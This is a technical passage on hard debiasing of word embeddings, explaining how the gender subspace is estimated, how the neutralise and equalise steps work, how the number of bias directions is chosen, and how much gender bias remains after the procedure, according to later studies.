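Bolukbasi et al. used the 300-dimensional Google News embeddings. From the 50,000 most frequent entries they kept the lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, which left 26,377, and scaled each vector to length 1. They chose ten word pairs to define gender. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family terms (mother–father and daughter–son) and one of first names (Mary–John). The other four are more general: woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male.

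To check the pairs, Bolukbasi et al. asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to list words that are gendered by definition (such as "waitress") and words that are gendered by stereotype (such as "sewing"). From each list they took the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. For each pair, they then classified every word by which member of the pair it lay closer to. Accuracy was 92% on definitional words and 89% on stereotypical words for she–he, 75% and 87% for Mary–John, and 84% and 75% for female–male. Even well-chosen pairs therefore differ in whether they better capture definitional or stereotypical gender, which is a good reason to combine them.

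The algorithm combines them in a matrix $C$. Its input is a list of defining sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, each containing words that differ mainly in gender. With $\mu_i$ as the average vector of set $i$,

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{w \in S_i} (w - \mu_i)(w - \mu_i)^\top$$

The bias subspace is the span of the top $k$ singular vectors of $C$, where $k$ is what this account calls the rank $r$.

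For pairs, the deviations $w - \mu_i$ are the rows of the pair-centred matrix $W$ described earlier, for which $W^\top W = \tfrac12 D^\top D$. The factor $1/|S_i|$ halves this again, so

$$C = \frac12 W^\top W = \frac14 D^\top D$$

Vargas and Cotterell point out that the SVD of $C$ is the same as its eigendecomposition, because $C$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors are therefore the right singular vectors of the difference matrix $D$, in the same order and with the same shares of the total. With $k = 1$, the gender direction $g$ is the first of these vectors.

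The same holds for larger sets, with a different scale. In a set of $m$ words, the squared deviations from the average can be rewritten in terms of the differences between members, and the set's contribution to $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{j<l} (w_j - w_l)(w_j - w_l)^\top$$

A set of three words for religions would add three rows to the difference matrix, each divided by 3. The definition in terms of sets is equivalent to an SVD of differences.

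Bolukbasi and colleagues set $k$ to 1 because one direction explained most of the variance across their ten pairs (about 61% in a rerun on the full vocabulary in Responsibly's *Demo*). They cautioned that the gender subspace "could be higher dimensional", and all their algorithms work for subspaces of any rank. Their chart of the variance is a slightly imprecise guide to the variance in $C$, because they scaled every difference to length 1 for the chart, while $C$ uses the differences at their original lengths.

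In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) ran the algorithm with $k = 2$ on embeddings they had trained on newspaper text and on Wikipedia. In their version, one direction explained only a little over 40% of the variance. For the Wikipedia embeddings, using a second direction lowered the WEAT effect size from 1.28 to 1.05 for art and maths words, and from 1.81 to 1.67 for career and family words. For the newspaper embeddings, the scores for art and maths words were the same with either rank. Other work fixes the rank at one in software. The function in *bias direction*, part of the AllenNLP language-processing library, returns a single direction from paired differences.

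### Neutralise and equalise

Once the subspace $B$ is known, hard debiasing changes the vectors in two steps. Neutralising applies to gender-neutral words. It subtracts the component $w_B$ inside the subspace and scales what remains back to length 1:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|}$$

After this step a neutral word has no component in $B$, so its direct bias is zero. For the full set of 3 million Google News vectors, Responsibly gives a direct bias of 0.073 for occupations before the procedure and about 0.000000002 after it. This drop only confirms that the code works, since the procedure removes exactly the quantity that direct bias measures.

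Equalising applies to pairs, or larger sets, of gendered words, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". For each set, let $\mu$ be the average vector and $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ the part of that average outside $B$. Every word $w$ in the set becomes

$$w \;\leftarrow\; \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; \frac{w_B - \mu_B}{\|w_B - \mu_B\|}$$

All the words in the set now share the vector $\nu$ outside the subspace. Their components inside it are centred on zero and then scaled so that each word has length 1. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths, $\|\nu\|^2$ and $1 - \|\nu\|^2$, add up to the word's squared length of 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't explain the scaling factor $\sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}$, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues later supplied a proof.

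Neutralising and equalising together guarantee that every neutralised word is equally far from both members of an equalised pair. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the members, their difference lies entirely inside $B$, where the neutral word $w$ has no component, so $w \cdot (e_1 - e_2) = 0$. Since all the vectors have length 1, equal inner products mean equal distances. Neutralising alone doesn't achieve this. In the original embedding, for example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than in other gendered pairs. Removing the component along $g$ from "babysit" leaves the part of the gap that comes from other differences between the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather". Equalising removes those differences, but only for the pairs on the list.

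The algorithm centres the components inside $B$ because of pairs like "male" and "female". Both words lie on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further along, perhaps because people use "male" mostly where a man is unexpected, as in "male nurse". If the algorithm rescaled the components without centring them first, the two words would end up with the same vector.

Equalising has a side effect that the formula makes easy to miss. Responsibly's rerun lists the gender components of each pair before and after the step, with positive values on the female side:

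| Pair | Components before | Gap before | Components after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.469, −0.362 | 0.831 | ±0.443 | 0.886 |
| queen, king | 0.349, −0.147 | 0.497 | ±0.430 | 0.859 |
| grandmother, grandfather | 0.215, −0.167 | 0.381 | ±0.366 | 0.732 |
| girl, boy | 0.318, −0.083 | 0.401 | ±0.295 | 0.589 |
| Females, Males | 0.190, 0.061 | 0.130 | ±0.356 | 0.713 |

The gender gap widens in every row. To see why, let $\delta$ be the original distance between the two words and $m$ their average component along $g$. The average of two vectors of length 1 has squared length $1 - \delta^2/4$, so $\|\nu\|^2 = 1 - \delta^2/4 - m^2$, and the distance between the words after equalising is

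$$2\sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4m^2}$$

This is never less than $\delta$. "King" and "queen" started about 0.84 apart, with a gap of 0.50 along $g$, and end up 0.86 apart, all of it along $g$. Equalising therefore replaces every difference between counterparts, including those unrelated to gender, with a larger gender difference, and doesn't bring them closer together. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention one drawback. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalising removes that distinction from the vectors.

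With $k = 1$, equalising also works only for pairs. In one dimension, a centred component divided by its own length is either $+g$ or $-g$. In a set of three words, at least two get the same sign and therefore the same vector. Balancing three religions in this way requires a subspace of at least two dimensions.

### A softer version, and the choice of neutral words

Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a gentler alternative, soft debiasing. It looks for one linear transformation $T$ of the whole space that keeps the inner products between words close to their original values while shrinking the components of neutral words in the bias subspace. If the columns of $W$ are all the word vectors, those of $N$ are the neutral ones and those of $B$ are the bias directions, $T$ minimises

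$$\left\|(TW)^\top (TW) - W^\top W\right\|_F^2 + \lambda \left\|(TN)^\top (TB)\right\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A large $\lambda$ pushes the neutral words' gender components towards zero, as neutralising does. They used 0.2, and found the result less effective at removing stereotypes than hard debiasing.

Both versions require a list of neutral words. There are far fewer gendered words than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated everything else as neutral. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "brother" and "wife", then went through the matches by hand. "Mating" matched because its definition mentions a male and a female, but they left it off the list. When in doubt they called a word neutral, which left 218 gender-specific words.

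To cover the other 3 million entries, they trained a linear support vector machine on the 26,377 words and ran it on the rest, which brought the list to 6,449 words. Its accuracy of over 99% is not informative, since fewer than 1% of the training words were gender-specific and a classifier that labeled every word neutral would also have exceeded 99%. When they weighted the two classes equally, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words that are flagged, was only 0.63. Both kinds of error matter because a neutral word wrongly put on the list keeps all its bias, while a gendered word left off it loses its gender.

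The list also varies. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the same method and got 2,141 gender-specific words for their newspaper embeddings and 7,146 for Wikipedia. The file that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released with their code contains 1,441 words, so someone who uses it neutralises about 5,000 more words than their paper did.

### What the method changed

The gender direction agrees with people's stereotypes. Ten crowd workers rated whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and their ratings correlated with the occupations' positions along "she" minus "he" (rank correlation 0.51). The positions were also similar in embeddings trained on web pages with a different algorithm, GloVe (rank correlation 0.81). But the components along this direction are small. The direct bias is 0.08, so removing the direction shortens a typical occupation's vector by only about 0.3%.

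That helps explain why scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On two benchmarks that compare the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings, hard debiasing changed the scores from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. The analogy score stayed at 57.0. Soft debiasing gave almost the same results.

The main evidence that bias fell comes from a different analogy test. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 pairs of words $x$ and $y$ whose difference points the same way as "she" minus "he". Each pair's score is the cosine between the two differences if $x$ and $y$ are at most 1 apart, and zero otherwise. Before debiasing, the pairs included sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 19% of them were judged stereotypes by a majority of the ten workers. After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs, like queen–king, stayed about the same. In the published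 ratings, these percentages count pairs with at least six votes out of ten. With a threshold of five votes, they would be 25% and 9%.

Much of the drop follows from how the test works. After hard debiasing, "she" minus "he" lies exactly along $g$, and the difference between two neutral words has no component along $g$, so any pair of neutral words scores zero. Nurse–surgeon therefore can't appear among the top 150, however closely "nurse" still clusters with other stereotypically female words. Only pairs containing a word from the gender-specific list can score above zero. All nine pairs that workers still judged to be stereotypes contain one, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper. "Hostess", "ballerina", "diva" and "maid" are on the original list of 218 words, so hard debiasing did not neutralise them.

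Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, object more broadly that analogies are a poor way to measure human biases in embeddings, though they don't doubt that embeddings contain them. The usual code won't return any of the words in the question. If we ask it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", it can't answer "doctor", so it must give another word, which may look biased. When they lifted this restriction, the standard formula completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer". The generator of 150 pairs has a similar limit, because a word paired with itself always scores zero. It also couldn't have produced Bolukbasi et al.'s title analogy, because "computer programmer" is the 57,255th most frequent entry and the generator used only the top 50,000.

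It also applies to one of the successes. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding gives "nurse" and the hard-debiased one gives "physician". In the standard formula, the answer is the word whose vector is closest to "doctor" plus "she" minus "he". After hard debiasing, adding "she" and subtracting "he" doesn't change how neutral words rank. The best neutral answer is therefore the neutral word closest to "doctor", apart from "doctor" itself, which the code excludes.

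### Measuring indirect bias with β

Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the similarity between two neutral words comes from gender. They proposed a measure of this indirect bias, which is one form of associative bias. For two words $w$ and $v$ of length 1, with $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ the parts left after removing $g$,

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{1}{w \cdot v}\left(w \cdot v - \frac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}\right)$$

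The fraction inside the brackets is the similarity of the words after neutralising, so β is the share of the original similarity that disappears. Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.25 and gender components of 0.3 and 0.4. Removing the direction takes away 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which leaves 0.13. Rescaling the vectors raises this to about 0.149, so β is (0.25 − 0.149)/0.25, or about 40%.

Bolukbasi et al. used the line from "football" to "softball" as a test case. The five occupations furthest towards "softball" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. For "receptionist", β was 67%, so most of its similarity to "softball" came from gender. For "pitcher", it was −1%, the desired result, since pitchers play softball. β can be negative because rescaling can raise the similarity slightly. At the football end, β was 2% for "footballer" and 42% for "maestro". After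 debiasing, the top five at the softball end were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Responsibly's rerun gives the same 67% for "receptionist" and 42% for "maestro", but only 17% for "businessman", compared with 31% in the paper.

β is tied to the single direction $g$. If "receptionist" and "softball" also share a component along a second gender direction, β counts that part of their similarity as having nothing to do with gender. After neutralising, β is zero for every pair of neutral words, whatever associations remain. The authors acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and called the softball result a promising qualitative improvement. Gonen and Goldberg later showed that most of the clustering by gender survives.

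### What carries over to other ranks

As Jahan states, setting $r = 1$ gives the same direction as the estimate of Bolukbasi and colleagues, provided that the rows of $D$ are uncentred differences between vectors scaled in the same way. The equivalence covers only the estimate, because plain projection removal does not fully reproduce what hard debiasing then does with that direction.

Hard debiasing and plain projection treat neutral words almost identically. Both subtract the component along $g$, but hard debiasing then rescales the vector to length 1. The rescaling does not affect software that compares vectors by cosine, which ignores length, but it slightly affects software that uses raw inner products or distances.

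Plain projection and hard debiasing have opposite effects on gendered words. Plain projection removes the gender component from "king" and "queen" as it does from every other vector, much as Schmidt's method did, and keeps their other differences. Hard debiasing deletes the other differences and widens the gender gap from 0.50 to 0.86. Hand-made lists and a classifier determine which words get which treatment. No such lists exist for a transformer's activations, because the vector for a sentence may contain both a legitimate reference to someone's gender and a stereotype about their job.

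A good test result for a hard-debiased embedding is therefore weak evidence that removing one direction works on its own, and a bad result may be due to the word lists rather than the rank. Testing whether one direction is enough requires changing only $k$ while keeping the lists, equalising and scaling fixed, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did when they went from one direction to two.

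## How many directions the paired differences show

The usual argument for keeping one direction relies on the spectrum, which lists each squared singular value of the difference matrix as a share of their total. For the ten gender pairs in the Google News embeddings, the first share is about 60% and the second about 13%. This drop is weaker evidence for one direction than it looks, because the SVD sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, which makes the shares fall whatever the data.

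### Random vectors also give a decay

Ten paired differences span at most ten dimensions, even in a 300-dimensional space. Ten directions can therefore always account for all of their variance, an average of 10% each. Any finding that a few directions explain nearly all the variance depends partly on the small number of pairs used.

For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the spectrum of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws. Such vectors are almost orthogonal, but their cosines vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. These chance overlaps spread the shares from about 13% for the first direction to about 7% for the last. The shares for the gender pairs drop far more steeply, so the pairs must have something in common.

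Differences between real words overlap more than random vectors of the same dimension do. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, drew 100,000 random sets of four words and compared the difference between two of them with the difference between the other two. The cosines averaged 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09, about the same as for random vectors in 120 dimensions. The principal components of ten differences between unrelated words should therefore explain from roughly 15% of the variance for the first down to 6% for the last.

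Dev and Phillips took the differences between the words in ten gendered pairs, projected their vocabulary of 100,000 words into the ten-dimensional space those differences span, and computed the singular values. The first was almost twice the second, and the rest declined gradually. For comparison, they replaced the gendered pairs with half-random pairs such as chair–woman, with pairs of random words, and with random unit vectors. The half-random pairs gave a smaller but still clear drop after the first value, while the random pairs and random vectors gave none. They concluded that there is "roughly one important gender direction".

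The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Their singular values measure how the whole vocabulary varies within the ten-dimensional space. A direction can come first because words in general vary most along it, even if it doesn't separate "she" from "he". The half-random pairs also show that a drop needn't come from gender. Ten differences like "chair" minus "woman" don't isolate gender, but they share whatever the gendered words have in common, such as referring to people.

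Dev and Phillips also found two components well above the others when they swapped every occurrence of the words in 75 gendered pairs and trained new embeddings on the resulting text. They suggest that swapping fixes explicit mentions of gender but misses implicit ones. A simpler cause may be gaps in their word list. A complete swap only renames words, so it should reverse every difference and leave the spectrum unchanged. But their list matches "him" with "her" and has no entry for "his", so "he lost his keys" becomes "she lost his keys". Such inconsistent text could create a second direction by itself.

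### A benchmark with one direction built in

The random baselines show only that the pairs share something. To decide between one direction and several, we need to know what the spectrum looks like when the pairs share exactly one.

Suppose that $n$ differences all have length 1 and that any two of them have cosine $\rho$. This happens if each is a mixture of a common direction $g$ and a quirk $q_i$ of its own,

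$$d_i = \sqrt{\rho}\; g + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; q_i$$

where the quirks are orthogonal to $g$ and to one another. The cosines are the entries of $DD^\top$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $D^\top D$:

$$DD^\top = (1-\rho)\, I + \rho\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Multiplying the matrix by $\mathbf{1}$ gives $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times $\mathbf{1}$, so that is one eigenvalue. Any vector whose entries add up to zero just gets multiplied by $1-\rho$, which accounts for the other $n-1$ eigenvalues. They all add up to $n$, so the shares are

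$$\text{first} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}, \qquad \text{each of the rest} = \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

With ten pairs and a cosine of 0.5, the first share is 55% and the other nine are 5% each. We should therefore expect a first share near one half if gender has a single direction and half of each difference is specific to its pair, so the other 45% isn't evidence of more gender directions.

Even in this ideal case, the first singular vector lies about 17 degrees from $g$, because it points along the average difference, which still contains a little of every quirk. Removing more of the ten directions doesn't help, because the missing part of $g$ is orthogonal to all of them. Using 100 pairs reduces the angle to under 6 degrees.

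The cosine of 0.5 is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues report it as the average among the differences for the ten standard pairs in the Google News embeddings. They don't say whether that average includes each difference's cosine with itself, which is 1. If it does, the average between different pairs is (50 − 10)/90, or 0.44, and the benchmark for the first share falls from 55% to 50%.

### The ten pairs one by one

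Responsibly's output for hard debiasing helps to settle this. It lists each word's component along $g$ and the size of that component after equalising. As shown earlier, equalising leaves the two words in a pair $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4m^2}$ apart, where $\delta$ is their original distance and $m$ their average component. We can therefore calculate the length of each pair's original difference and how much of it lies along $g$.

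| Pair | Squared length | Share along $g$ | Rest, as % of total for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| herself–himself | 0.64 | 90% | 1.1 |
| she–he | 0.77 | 89% | 1.4 |
| her–his | 0.73 | 83% | 2.0 |
| woman–man | 0.47 | 67% | 2.6 |
| daughter–son | 0.31 | 56% | 2.3 |
| girl–boy | 0.29 | 55% | 2.2 |
| gal–guy | 1.05 | 50% | 8.7 |
| mother–father | 0.42 | 48% | 3.7 |
| Mary–John | 0.95 | 32% | 10.9 |
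| female–male | 0.32 | 12% | 4.7 |

The paired differences have a total squared length of 5.95, of which 3.60 (60.5%) lies along $g$. This share equals the first one in Responsibly's spectrum. The three pronoun pairs contribute just over half of the 3.60, so this gender direction is largely a pronoun direction. The difference between "female" and "male", the two words that name the attribute, has only a small component along $g$.

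The ten differences have an average cosine of 0.744 with $g$. If we scale them all to length 1, the average of all 100 cosines among them equals the squared length of their average vector, which is at least 0.744², or 0.55. Leaving out the ten cosines of 1 gives at least 0.50 between different pairs, so 55% is the right benchmark here. (Zhang and colleagues used "mary" and "john" without capitals, so their average may differ a little.)

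The last column shows what is left of each pair's difference after removing $g$. If these leftovers were all at right angles to one another, they would equal the remaining shares of the spectrum: 10.9%, 8.7%, 4.7%, 3.7%, 2.6% and so on. The actual shares after the first are 12.7%, 9.9%, 4.8%, 4.1% and 2.5%. If several pairs shared a second gender direction, the second share would be well above the largest leftover, but it is only about two points higher. The second and third directions are probably little more than Mary–John and gal–guy, the two longest differences.

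This is better evidence for one direction than the steep drop, although it covers only ten pairs in one embedding. For fastText embeddings, Responsibly gives a first share of 53.1% and a second of 18.4%. That makes a second shared direction more plausible, but a single long difference could also produce a second share of that size.

### Components removed one after another

In June 2026 Kresin and colleagues published a study that measured both the spectrum of gender components in GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings and the effects of removing them, first cumulatively and then one at a time. The first component explained 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. (They must have used more than ten pairs, because otherwise ten components would explain all of the variance.) Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and removing any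 later component by itself had a negligible effect on it. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and no single component affected it strongly. Kresin and colleagues conclude that bias is "not purely low-rank".

The result for direct bias is almost automatic, as it was for hard debiasing. If $g$ is the first principal component, the other components are orthogonal to it, so removing them leaves a vector's projection onto $g$ unchanged.

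Their spectrum is steeper than the one-direction benchmark. The first component explains 48% of the variance, and there are more than ten pairs. If the parts specific to each pair were equal in length, the first five components would explain at most 69%, well below the reported figure. But unequal lengths can also make the spectrum this steep without a second shared direction. In Responsibly's word2vec spectrum, the first five components explain 92% of the variance.

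That leaves WEAT, which carries most of the weight in their argument. Kresin and colleagues score it as a plain difference in association, without dividing by a standard deviation. As noted earlier, this is an inner product of two differences, here called $t$ (between the names, say) and $s$ (between career and family words). Removing components $u_1, \dots, u_k$ turns it into

$$t \cdot s - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (t \cdot u_j)(s \cdot u_j)$$

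if we ignore the small changes in the vectors' lengths. Each product in the sum can be positive or negative. Suppose that $t$ has components of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 along the first three directions and 0.3 along a fourth that the word pairs don't reveal, and that $s$ has 0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The score starts at 0.15. It falls to 0.07 after the first removal, rises to 0.10 after the second and falls to 0.06 after the third. A WEAT score that goes up and down therefore says nothing about rank. It just means that the two differences agree along some components and disagree along others.

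A WEAT score is one number computed from two vectors, $s$ and $t$, so removing a single direction can bring it close to zero. If we remove the direction of $t$, nothing remains for $s$ to align with. Kresin and colleagues found that the components estimated from gendered word pairs are not the directions that matter for their test. This is a useful finding about alignment, but a single score can't show how many dimensions associative bias has. To estimate that number, one would need to run many tests with different kinds of words and find the smallest subspace whose removal lowers all the scores. Their conclusion may still be right, and the clustering that remains after debiasing also supports it.

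The steady growth in distortion mentioned earlier is also hard to interpret. Distortion is the average length of the part removed from each vector, so it can't shrink as $k$ grows, whichever directions one picks. Removing ten random directions from unit vectors in 300 dimensions would move them by about 0.18. Without a random baseline like this, we can't tell whether the later gender components hold more of a word's meaning than random directions do. The other measure, how many of a word's nearest neighbours stay the same, doesn't have to fall as $k$ grows. It did fall overall, but it also lacks a random baseline.

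### Different pairs, different directions

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of pairs matters by scoring 320 professions with each of the ten standard pairs separately. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned towards the same gender for all ten. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another changed a profession's direct bias by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary. By a closely related measure, "surgeon" leans male along she–he and female along woman–man, and switching from woman–man to king–queen reversed the gender lean of 91 professions. Capitalization also matters, since agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

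The one-direction benchmark also predicts these reversals, so they do not establish that there are many gender directions. Take a profession with a component of 0.03 along the common direction and −0.05 along the quirk of one pair. If the cosine between pairs is 0.5, the common direction and the quirk have equal weight in that pair's difference, so the profession falls on the opposite side for that pair. Many such reversals are bound to happen, because the typical occupation leans only slightly further along $g$ than expected by chance. The agreement between two pairs also rose with the cosine between their differences. The remedy is to average over more pairs, because adding directions would bring the quirks into the bias subspace.

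How the words are matched also changes the spectrum. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected the word lists, or seeds, that earlier researchers had used to measure bias. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated their experiments with 100-dimensional embeddings trained on newspaper articles, Wikipedia and book reviews. With correctly matched pairs, the first component was nearly always dominant, and male and female words lay at opposite ends of it. The words at the two ends of the second component were unrelated to gender, which supports keeping only the first. When they shuffled the lists, so that "woman" might be paired with "his" and "daughter" with "he", the share of variance explained usually declined more smoothly from one component to the next. "She" and "his" then ranked together at the top of the first component.

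Shuffling leaves the mean difference unchanged but increases the scatter around it. Let "she" be (1, 2), "he" (−1, 2), "woman" (1, −2) and "man" (−1, −2), with gender on the first axis and the contrast between pronouns and nouns on the second. The matched differences are both (2, 0), so the gender axis has a 100% share. The crossed differences, she–man and woman–he, are (2, 4) and (2, −4), so the pronoun–noun axis has the largest share, 80%, and removing it leaves gender untouched. As in the earlier example with an outlier, a large first share can belong to the wrong direction. Van der Togt and colleagues found a few seed sets whose first share was larger after shuffling.

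Shuffling the pairs changes the spectrum less when the words are all of one kind. Dev and Phillips paired ten male and ten female first names at random and got a spectrum much like that of correctly matched word pairs.

### Rules for choosing the rank

Researchers who don't fix $r$ at 1 often look for the point where the spectrum stops dropping sharply. Dev and Phillips justified a single direction this way, as did Bolukbasi and colleagues. In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) trained a chatbot, DialoGPT, to produce less biased text, and set $r$ to the smallest number of directions that together explain at least 50% of the total squared length of the differences.

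The formula is at least explicit, but the threshold is arbitrary, and small changes in the data can tip it. It gives one direction for both of Responsibly's spectra and two for that of Kresin and colleagues, whose first share is 48%. It would usually keep five directions for ten random vectors. It also depends on the number of pairs. Suppose that gender has exactly one direction and that the cosine between any two differences is 0.45:

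| Pairs | First share | Each further share | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5% | 5.5% | 1 |
| 20 | 47.75% | 2.75% | 2 |
| 100 | 45.55% | 0.55% | 10 |

With 100 pairs the estimate of the gender direction is at its best, yet the rule adds nine directions that are pure quirk.

Repeated words can cause the opposite error. For bias against Muslims, Barikeri and colleagues used five pairs, two of which contain "christian" and two "christianity". If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, the differences $a - c$ and $b - c$ still have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain $c$. A list with repeated words can therefore pass the 50% mark on one direction that is partly the vector of the repeated word.

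Another rule, called parallel analysis, is to keep the directions whose shares exceed those of random vectors. With the baseline from Bolukbasi and colleagues, this rule keeps one direction for word2vec and two for fastText. The second share for word2vec is 12.7%, about what the largest share would be by chance. But that baseline assumes the differences all have the same length, and these do not. A fairer version would remove the first direction, replace what is left of each difference with a random vector of the same length, and check whether the real second share is still larger than the largest share from the random vectors.

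All these rules judge directions by the same pairs that produced them. A held-out test would estimate the directions from some pairs and measure how much of the other pairs they capture:

$$H(r) = \frac{\sum_{h} \|P_r\, d_h\|^2}{\sum_{h} \|d_h\|^2}$$

The sums run over the held-out pairs, and $P_r$ projects onto the top $r$ directions estimated from the remaining pairs. In the one-direction benchmark with ten pairs for estimation and a cosine of 0.5, the share captured within those ten pairs rises from 55% to 100% as $r$ goes from 1 to 10. On new pairs, $H(1)$ is about 45% and each further direction adds well under 1%. If many pairs shared a second gender direction, $H$ would rise clearly again at $r = 2$. The split should separate kinds of words, for example by estimating from pronouns and family terms and testing on names. Holding out her–his while estimating from she–he would make the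 test too easy, because the two differences are so similar.

Dev and Phillips came close to this design for race and age. They estimated a direction from half of the names in each group and ran WEAT on the other half, averaging over three splits. Removing one direction lowered the score from 1.80 to 0.43 for African-American and European-American names, from 1.46 to 0.48 for Hispanic and European-American names, and only from 0.92 to 0.70 for names typical of older and younger people. The weak result for age could mean that age needs more directions, or that a few names don't represent it well. Repeating the test with $r = 2$ and $r = 3$ would help distinguish these explanations. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of any improvement or damage comes simply from deleting dimensions. If $r$ is chosen by such a test, the final score should come from a third set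 of names, because a rank chosen for its score on one set will look better on that set than it is.

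## What remains after one direction is removed

Removing the gender direction from a set of word vectors leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged. This follows from the formula for the cosine. Words that share a stereotype therefore still lie close together, which is the best-known objection to the method.

### Why neighbourhoods survive

Take two words of length 1, $w$ and $v$, with components $a$ and $b$ along $g$. Removing $g$ subtracts the product $ab$ from their inner product and shortens both vectors slightly, so their cosine becomes

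$$\cos(w_\perp, v_\perp) = \frac{w \cdot v - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Suppose $w$ and another word have a similarity of 0.50 and both lean female with a component of 0.2, more than twice the average for occupations. The product of their components is 0.04, so the inner product falls to 0.46, and dividing by 0.96 brings the similarity up to 0.48. If a male-leaning word has a component of −0.2 and a similarity to $w$ of 0.10, the product is −0.04, and the similarity rises to 0.14/0.96, or about 0.15. The other female-leaning word is still by far the closer neighbour. With components of this size, two neighbours can change places only if their similarities were already within about 0.1 of each other.

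*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) plots the neighbours of "nurse" in word2vec vectors. Before hard debiasing, they include "prostitute", "seamstress" and "schoolteacher". Afterwards, the neighbours fit the meaning of "nurse" better but still include "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper".

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, projecting out a subspace is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. The guarantee covers only the word pairs that define the subspace. In a corpus that is unbiased in this sense, "nurse" would be as strongly associated with "he" as with "she", but it could still appear near "housekeeper" as often as before. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text, also failed to remove this kind of indirect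 bias.

### Five tests on hard-debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remains after debiasing. They took the hard-debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released and excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", which left 26,189 words. They labelled words as male or female by their component along "he" minus "she" before debiasing.

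In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without giving it the labels. The clusters matched the labels for 99.9% of the words in the original vectors and still matched for 92.5% after debiasing.

Next they measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that were labelled male. After debiasing, the correlation between this share and the word's original gender component fell only from 0.741 to 0.686 across the vocabulary, and from 0.747 to 0.606 for professions. Squaring the correlations for professions shows that neighbours accounted for 56% of the variation in original bias before debiasing and 37% after.

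They also ran three WEAT tests on the debiased vectors, using first names because the method already handles words like "girl" and "brother" well. Male names were still more strongly associated with career than family words, with maths than arts, and with science than arts. The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467, which are evidence that the associations remain but don't measure how much weaker they became.

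Finally, they trained a classifier with a curved boundary (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25% on the original vectors and 88.88% on the debiased ones. Random guessing would give 50%. The test mimics a system that has learned to penalise some stereotypically female words and then penalises others that were not in its training data.

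Gonen and Goldberg concluded that debiasing methods are "mostly hiding the bias". They found even more bias in GN-GloVe, where the classifier's accuracy was 96.53%. GN-GloVe vectors are trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, repeated two of the tests on hard-debiased GloVe vectors. Clustering accuracy fell further, to 79.0%, but the nonlinear classifier still reached 94.6%. A linear classifier reached 92.5%, so most of the recoverable information lies along directions other than the one removed.

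### A curved subspace does no better

Before Dawkins's result, a possible explanation for why gender survives removal was that its effect is curved, so a flat subspace fits it badly. Vargas and Cotterell tested this by running Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test on the curved versions described earlier.

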